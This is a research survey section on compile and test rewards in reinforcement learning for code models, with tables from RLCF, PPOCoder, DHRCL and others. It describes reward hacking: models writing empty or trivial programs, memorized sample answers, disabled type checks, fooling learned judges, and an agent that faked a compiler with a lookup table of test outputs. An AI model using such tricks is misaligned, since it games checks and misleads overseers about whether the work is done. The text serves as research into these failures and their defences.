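RLCF used a stricter compiler, so its results should be more informative about errors in names and types. Jain and colleagues charted the average number of errors per Java program in several categories, and errors became less common in all three of their models. They discuss only the general decline, not which categories fell most. The decline is consistent with Korbak and colleagues' finding that a compile reward reduced almost every type of error in Python.

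The published rates are enough to calculate what replaced the compile errors. They are percentages of single samples on MBJP, a set of basic Java problems.

| Model | Compile error | Doesn't finish the tests | Wrong answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 39.3 → 28.2 | 6.1 → 8.2 | 50.1 → 58.5 | 4.5 → 5.1 |
| CodeT5 | 43.6 → 37.3 | 7.6 → 8.6 | 44.7 → 47.8 | 4.2 → 6.3 |
| GPT-2 | 55.6 → 46.9 | 5.1 → 8.5 | 37.5 → 42.6 | 1.9 → 2.0 |

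After RLCF, CodeGen's compile errors fell by 11.1 percentage points, while wrong answers rose by 8.4, crashes by 2.2 and correct programs by only 0.5. GPT-2's results were similar. Both models started out much weaker than PPOCoder's, which helps explain why their results look far worse. Only about 7% of CodeGen's compiling programs were correct before RLCF, so even filtering out every program that failed to compile would have replaced most compile errors with wrong answers.

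### Qwen3-8B still makes syntax errors

DHRCL gives the most recent breakdown and uses a much stronger model. Wang and colleagues classified the Python programs that Qwen3-8B wrote for six benchmarks after training with each of five rewards. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of correct programs among those that ran to the end.

| Reward | Syntax error | Runtime error | Timeout | Wrong answer | Correct | Correct among finished |
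|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.7% | 44.8% | 57.8% |
| Pass or fail | 7.3% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 32.0% | 47.9% | 59.9% |
| Share of tests passed | 6.8% | 8.1% | 3.8% | 32.9% | 48.4% | 59.5% |
| AceCoder | 7.1% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 32.1% | 48.5% | 60.2% |
| VeRPO | 6.2% | 7.4% | 3.5% | 33.7% | 49.2% | 59.3% |
| DHRCL | 4.8% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 36.1% | 50.3% | 58.2% |

DHRCL cut syntax errors, runtime errors and timeouts by about 40% each. Wrong answers rose from 32.7% to 36.1% and now make up nearly three quarters of all failures.

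The last column helps explain DHRCL's lead. With the pass-or-fail reward, 79.9% of programs ran to the end, and 59.9% of those were correct. With DHRCL, 86.4% ran to the end, but only 58.2% of those were correct, about the same as before training. DHRCL came out ahead because more of its programs finished running and could be tested. It wasn't better at choosing the right algorithm, though the additional programs that finished may have been for harder problems, which would lower the share that were correct.

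An initial syntax error rate of 8.0% is surprisingly high compared with the contest study, where such errors seem to affect about 1% or fewer of the seven models' programs. Some of the errors might come from unfinished answers, since a program cut off at the length limit usually doesn't parse. The paper also reports the rate inconsistently, because its main results list a syntax accuracy of 88.1% before training and 92.8% after DHRCL, which implies error rates of 11.9% and 7.2%. By either set of figures, about two fifths of the syntax errors disappeared.

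One DHRCL ablation comes close to testing the effect of adding a compile reward to a unit-test reward. Wang and colleagues compared a reward based only on the share of tests passed with one that also credited valid syntax, keeping the rest of the method fixed.

| Reward | Programs that parse | Programs that run | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 89.3% | 78.5% | 48.4% |
| Tests and syntax | 91.7% | 79.3% | 49.0% |
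| Tests and execution | 89.9% | 81.7% | 48.8% |
| Tests, syntax and execution | 92.4% | 82.1% | 49.7% |

The syntax credit raised the share of programs that parsed by 2.4 percentage points, but the share that ran rose by only 0.8 points and the share that were correct by 0.6. The gain in correctness is small but probably real, since each figure is an average of three training runs and results varied by only about 0.3 points between runs. The net gain in correct programs was a quarter of the net gain in parsing programs, whereas 54% of all parsing programs were correct under the tests-only reward. The programs that parse only because of a syntax reward therefore seem more likely than average to have other errors.

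### Testing the filtering prediction

In theory, an ideal compile reward with a KL penalty only filters out programs that don't compile, so for each task it leaves the pass rate among compiling programs unchanged. Published results allow a rough test of this. The fourth column below multiplies PPOCoder's new compile rate by the old pass rate among compiling translations, which gives the share of translations that would be correct if training had only filtered.

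| Translation | Pass rate among compiling, before | After | Correct with filtering alone | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 69% | 87% | 57.2% | 72.1% |
| Python to Java | 31% | 55% | 28.4% | 51.1% |
| C++ to Python | 49% | 58% | 48.7% | 57.1% |
| Java to Python | 42% | 52% | 42.4% | 52.1% |
| Java to C++ | 87% | 82% | 69.7% | 65.6% |
| Python to C++ | 65% | 59% | 43.3% | 39.0% |
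| Overall | 56% | 65% | 48.3% | 56.3% |

Filtering would account for about 16 of the 24 points that PPOCoder gained, leaving about 8 to explain. That remainder may be an underestimate, because filtering can lower a pass rate pooled over easy and hard tasks.

This pooling effect alone may explain the two declines in translations into C++. The declines are also small enough to be chance, because each percentage point is only about three functions. The rises in translations into Java are much too large to be chance.

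The Java translations improved in ways beyond compiling, most likely because the model was also rewarded for matching a reference solution. Among translations that compile, that reward favors those with the right data flow. The reference solutions and the test functions both come from the website GeeksforGeeks, so a model that learned to imitate the references may have had an advantage on the tests, even without exact duplicates.

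PPOCoder's results on MBPP help to separate these influences. Here the basic reward was the four-grade scale, which includes unit tests.

| Reward | Compile rate | pass@1 | Pass rate among compiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 3.4% | 7% |
| Four grades | 71.2% | 16.4% | 23% |
| Four grades and data flow | 75.4% | 21.2% | 28% |
| Four grades and syntax tree | 90.2% | 18.3% | 20% |
| All | 96.5% | 26.1% | 27% |

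Filtering the original model's output so that every program compiled could have raised pass@1 only to about 7%. The graded reward raised it to 16.4%, so the tests most likely contributed far more to the gain than the compile grade did. Adding the data-flow term raised the compile rate by 4 points and pass@1 by 5, while adding the syntax-tree term raised the compile rate by 19 points but pass@1 by only 2. Shojaee and colleagues attribute the syntax-tree term's weaker pass@1 to other complex factors. A simpler explanation is that rewarding programs whose syntax trees match the solution's mostly teaches the model grammar, and that many of the programs it made grammatical were still wrong.

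RLCF is a better test of the compiler's own contribution because its reward used no unit tests and one of its control models had only a compile reward. These are the pass rates among compiling programs after each kind of training:

| Training | CodeGen | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| More Java | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Compile reward only | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| RLCF, discriminator not trained beforehand | not reported | 8.1% |
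| RLCF | 7.1% | 10.1% |

With only a compile reward, both models ended below the level expected from filtering. The drop for CodeT5 is too small to mean much on its own, but a reward based only on mypy had a similar effect on the much stronger Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

Only CodeT5 under full RLCF shows a clear rise. This rise seems to depend on the discriminator, since most of it disappears when the discriminator isn't trained beforehand. CodeGen also had a trained discriminator but gained nothing by this measure, and Jain and colleagues don't explain why.

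## Code that compiles but does not do the task

A program that does nothing can pass the compiler just as a full solution can, and it is much easier to write. In the RLCF study's compile-only control, CodeGen may have shifted toward writing such programs, since its code compiled more often after training but solved fewer problems.

### What different checkers accept

These four Python files all define a function that should return the largest number in a list:

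```python
# E
def largest(xs):
    pass

# F
def largest(xs: list[int]) -> int:
    return 0

# G
from typing import Any
def largest(xs: Any) -> Any:
    return xs.maximum()

# H
# type: ignore
def largest(xs: list[int]) -> int:
    return "seven"
```

Python's `py_compile` accepts all four. Mypy in strict mode rejects only E, because E has no annotations. F has no type errors. In G, mypy allows every operation on a value of type `Any`, including a call to a method that lists don't have. The comment at the top of H switches off type checking for the whole file.

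Other languages differ on the empty function but not on much else:

| Program | `py_compile` | mypy (strict) | javac | `gcc -c` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank file | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Empty body in a function that should return an integer | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| `return 0` | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

TypeScript's `any` works like Python's `Any` and is easy to overlook. *Dynamic Program Slices Change How Developers Diagnose Gradual Run-Time Type Errors* (2025) explains that a function parameter with no annotation gets this type by default. In the study's screening test, which showed developers a program as plain text, 15 of 30 submissions contained mistakes about `any`.

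A model that completes or repairs code can also earn the reward without doing the task. If the given code is `def largest(xs):` followed by `best = xs[0]`, it already compiles, so the model can add nothing. In a repair task, the model can delete the function that contains the errors, which would earn points under Zhang's reward for reducing error counts.

### What researchers expected and what they saw

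Wang and colleagues warned about two of these tricks in the CompCoder paper. A string of whitespace compiles, and a completion can easily compile without doing the task when the code before it is already valid. They add that reinforcement learning is good at exploiting such loopholes, but they don't report how often this happened.

Jain and colleagues used a thought experiment to reject a compiler as the only check on generated code, writing that "many ridiculous programs compile". Their concern that a model might end its program immediately was also a prediction.

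Other researchers have observed the problem in training. Korbak and colleagues reported a model that switched to one-line functions before either of these papers appeared. Yao and colleagues' models later wrote empty files or only comments when the reward measured only code quality.

In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to write small web apps in React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. A program counted as compiling if it converted to HTML and a browser could render it without an error. With a reward based only on the compiler and ESLint, a JavaScript linter, the compile rate rose to about 74%, but the quality of the pages stagnated. The model had learned to write a heading and a few labelled input boxes followed by repeated or meaningless words, which the browser showed as a blank page.

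Yang and colleagues don't report what share of the pages were blank, and they ran each setup only once. Their published example, a crop rotation planner, also contains two unclosed strings, which a JavaScript parser would normally reject. The model may therefore have been exploiting a faulty compile check as well as the gap between compiling and working.

### How a rare trick takes over

A model learns tricks fastest when its serious attempts earn no reward. Suppose it writes eight programs for a hard task, and seven serious attempts fail to compile while a blank file succeeds. The GRPO formula for two reward levels gives the blank file an advantage of √7, or about +2.6, and each serious attempt −0.4. If all eight had compiled, the blank file's advantage would have been zero. The risk is therefore greatest for weak models on hard tasks, which is also where models can learn the most from a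 compile reward.

*Kevin* (2025) gives the same explanation for a problem in training models to write fast GPU programs. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation it was supposed to replace, sometimes inside a `try` statement. These copies were probably the only answers that earned a positive reward, so GRPO reinforced them strongly. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, but it used subtler tricks, such as rewriting only the easy operations and leaving the compute-intensive ones unchanged.

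*X-Coder* (2026) reports one of the few published figures for how often a trained model's code contains tricks, although its reward was the share of tests passed, not compilation. The researchers read 700 programs that the model wrote for contest problems and found tricks in 60 of them, or 8.6%. Of these, 56 contained memorized answers to sample inputs. Only one of the 60 passed the hidden tests, and it also contained a real solution. In total, 134 of the 700 programs failed, and about 44% of those contained tricks, which fits the idea that models use tricks when they can't solve the problem.

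### Bans, minimum lengths and the KL penalty

Wang and colleagues counted whitespace as a failure and set a minimum length, which was the number of hidden tokens for completions and 96 tokens for whole functions, where the real functions had 128 to 170. These rules block blank files and output that stops early, but comments aren't whitespace, and a valid beginning followed by 25 tokens of comments still compiles. Setting the minimum to the hidden length also rules out correct completions that are shorter.

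Researchers can explicitly ban other tricks. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications, which formally state what a program should do. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the code meets them. Every program meets the specification `ensures true`, so it could score higher than a serious specification that the verifier can't prove. SpecRL gives a score of zero to such specifications, to `assume` statements (which make the verifier accept a claim without proof) and to any change in the original code. *Kevin* similarly gives zero to programs that call certain functions from the library they should replace. But a ban covers only the tricks its designer thought of, so a ban on the exact text `ensures true` would miss `ensures 1 == 1`.

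The KL penalty is more general, but a weak one can let a model settle on a single program, as explained in the theory section. This is easier with trivial code, because functions containing only `pass` are common in unfinished human code and the reference model may already write them occasionally. If the reference model writes a particular one once in 1,000 samples, always writing it incurs a KL penalty of 0.69 points at β = 0.1, while raising the compile rate from 50% to 100% adds a full point to the reward.

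### Does stable similarity rule out trivial code?

PPOCoder also rewards similarity to a reference solution, which should favor serious attempts over empty programs. But a program that fails to compile can never outscore one that compiles, so the model can still learn to write an empty program rather than a nearly correct one that doesn't compile.

Shojaee and colleagues argue that their model didn't switch to trivial code, because its completions stayed as similar to the original code as they were before training. The published figures partly support this, as they make a large-scale switch very unlikely. Exact matches have a similarity of 100, and their share stayed at 42.6%, so the remaining completions must have averaged about 45 before training and 46 afterwards. If a tenth of them had turned into trivial code with a similarity of 20, and the rest had stayed the same, their average would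 have fallen by about 2.5 points instead of rising by one.

Small evasions are another matter. Suppose the original code ends like this:

```python
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

A model that can't get the condition to parse could drop it and write `best = x` directly inside the loop. The function would then compile and look much like the original, but return the last number in the list instead of the largest. Edit similarity can hardly distinguish this from a harmless change. The same limitation applies to CompCoder, whose edit similarity also stayed level. For PPOCoder's translations, stable CodeBLEU scores are even weaker evidence, because the reward included the same kinds of syntax and data-flow matches.

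### Learned judges

A judge that reads the code can penalize an empty function without requiring a close match to a particular solution. RLCF's discriminator does this, and Yang and colleagues found that a stronger judge solved their blank-page problem. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each program and rate it from 0 to 10 for valid syntax, task completion and visual appeal. With this judge and a second one that looked at screenshots, the same model's compile rate exceeded 90%, up from 74% with the compiler and linter alone. Yang and colleagues consider the code judge necessary and the screenshot judge optional.

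The screenshot judge requires an extra model call for every sampled program, and its feedback can destabilize training. In one variant, the judge also saw the code and marked specific lines as faulty. At full weight, this feedback lowered the compile rate by 24 percentage points from its peak. The drop was 11 points when the feedback had a fifth of the weight, and 2 points when the judge had to score the screenshot before seeing the code.

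Models can also learn to fool a judge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to reward its answers. After about 450 training steps, the rewards no longer agreed with GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers. The model had learned to give answers that the judge wrongly accepted, such as a single `{` or a long string of gibberish.

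A compiler would catch the lone `{`, which is a good reason to keep both checks. RLCF uses both, running its discriminator only on code that compiles. But gibberish inside a comment would still compile, so the discriminator needs to be reliable on its own for such code.

### When partial credit rewards playing safe

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, trained models to improve a program over several attempts, using test results as feedback. In preliminary work, they used the share of tests passed as the correctness reward and found that it encouraged models to keep writing partly correct programs. They don't say how often this happened. For the main experiments, they switched to fixed steps:

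| Tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 |
| At least half, but not all | 0.2 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 0 |
| None | −0.1 |

Suppose a program passes 90% of the tests, and a complete rewrite has a 30% chance of passing all of them but otherwise passes none. With continuous credit, keeping the program earns 0.9 and the rewrite averages 0.3. With the fixed steps, keeping it earns 0.2 and the rewrite averages 0.23, so the rewrite is slightly better.

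A compile grade can create the same incentive. On CodeRL's scale, a trivial program that compiles but fails its tests gets −0.3. A serious attempt that succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails to compile gets an average of

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

The expected reward for a serious attempt exceeds the trivial program's −0.3 only if the chance of success, p, is above 35%. On harder problems, the model gets a higher expected reward by writing `return 0`. Under a pass-or-fail reward, any chance of success would make the serious attempt better. The ideal policy from the theory section avoids this problem because it writes only correct programs, but a real model must choose an approach without knowing whether it will succeed. The incentive disappears if failed attempts still compile and run, because they then receive the same −0.3 as the trivial program.

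Other graded rewards give trivial code more credit. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if the program also runs without crashing and 0.6 if it also prints any output. The remaining 0.4 depends on the tests. The program `print(0)` therefore earns at least 60% of the maximum on any task. Under COBALT's steps, a trivial program that passes no tests scores no better than one that doesn't compile.

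Partial credit helped slightly in the DHRCL experiments, where Qwen3-8B did better when rewarded for the share of tests passed than with a pass-or-fail reward. The DHRCL models wrote each program in a single attempt, whereas COBALT's could return the same partly correct program repeatedly.

### Unit tests as a gate

A gate withholds the smaller rewards until a program passes its tests. Chambon and colleagues use gates in some of their designs for rewarding speed, because a model could otherwise earn credit for code that is fast but wrong. A strict gate on the compile reward would prevent trivial code from earning it, but the reward would also no longer help on problems where no program passes.

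The compile gate in ChipSeek blocks code that fails to compile, but it doesn't stop an empty circuit design from earning the syntax reward. In EARL, an empty module with the right name and connections would also earn partial credit, and would fail only the final comparison with a reference circuit.

Tests can be too weak. *SpecBench* (2026) describes a coding agent, Codex, that was asked to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, where its "compiler" looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. *SimHack* (2026) creates such loopholes on purpose to study them. It gives a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing either the real tests or a weaker check. In one version, the model can write the function that tests its own code.

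Tests can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 problems and counted the edits that made a program pass a wrong test. After reinforcement learning on correct tests, the count for Qwen3-8B rose from 229 to 855. Adding examples with misleading feedback to the training data reduced the count to 85, but the model did slightly worse on a separate benchmark.

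### Shorter programs and less variety

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports the most direct recent evidence on the length and variety of outputs. A model was trained to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and was given partial credit for code that compiled but didn't verify. It quickly settled on short, repeated answers, and the similarity between outputs rose toward 1, the maximum. Some of these answers were templates that compiled without solving the task.

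The collapse had causes besides the build credit. Some specifications were so weak that a constant satisfied them, including one that only required the answer not to be negative. Others came with a helper function that already contained the solution. In these cases the model could earn the full reward without solving the task, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the collapse came from the build credit.

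Length alone is an unreliable warning sign, since Korbak and colleagues' models wrote one-liners in one experiment and long, repetitive functions in another. Including a compiler in the reward doesn't necessarily reduce useful variety, since RLCF improved pass@100.
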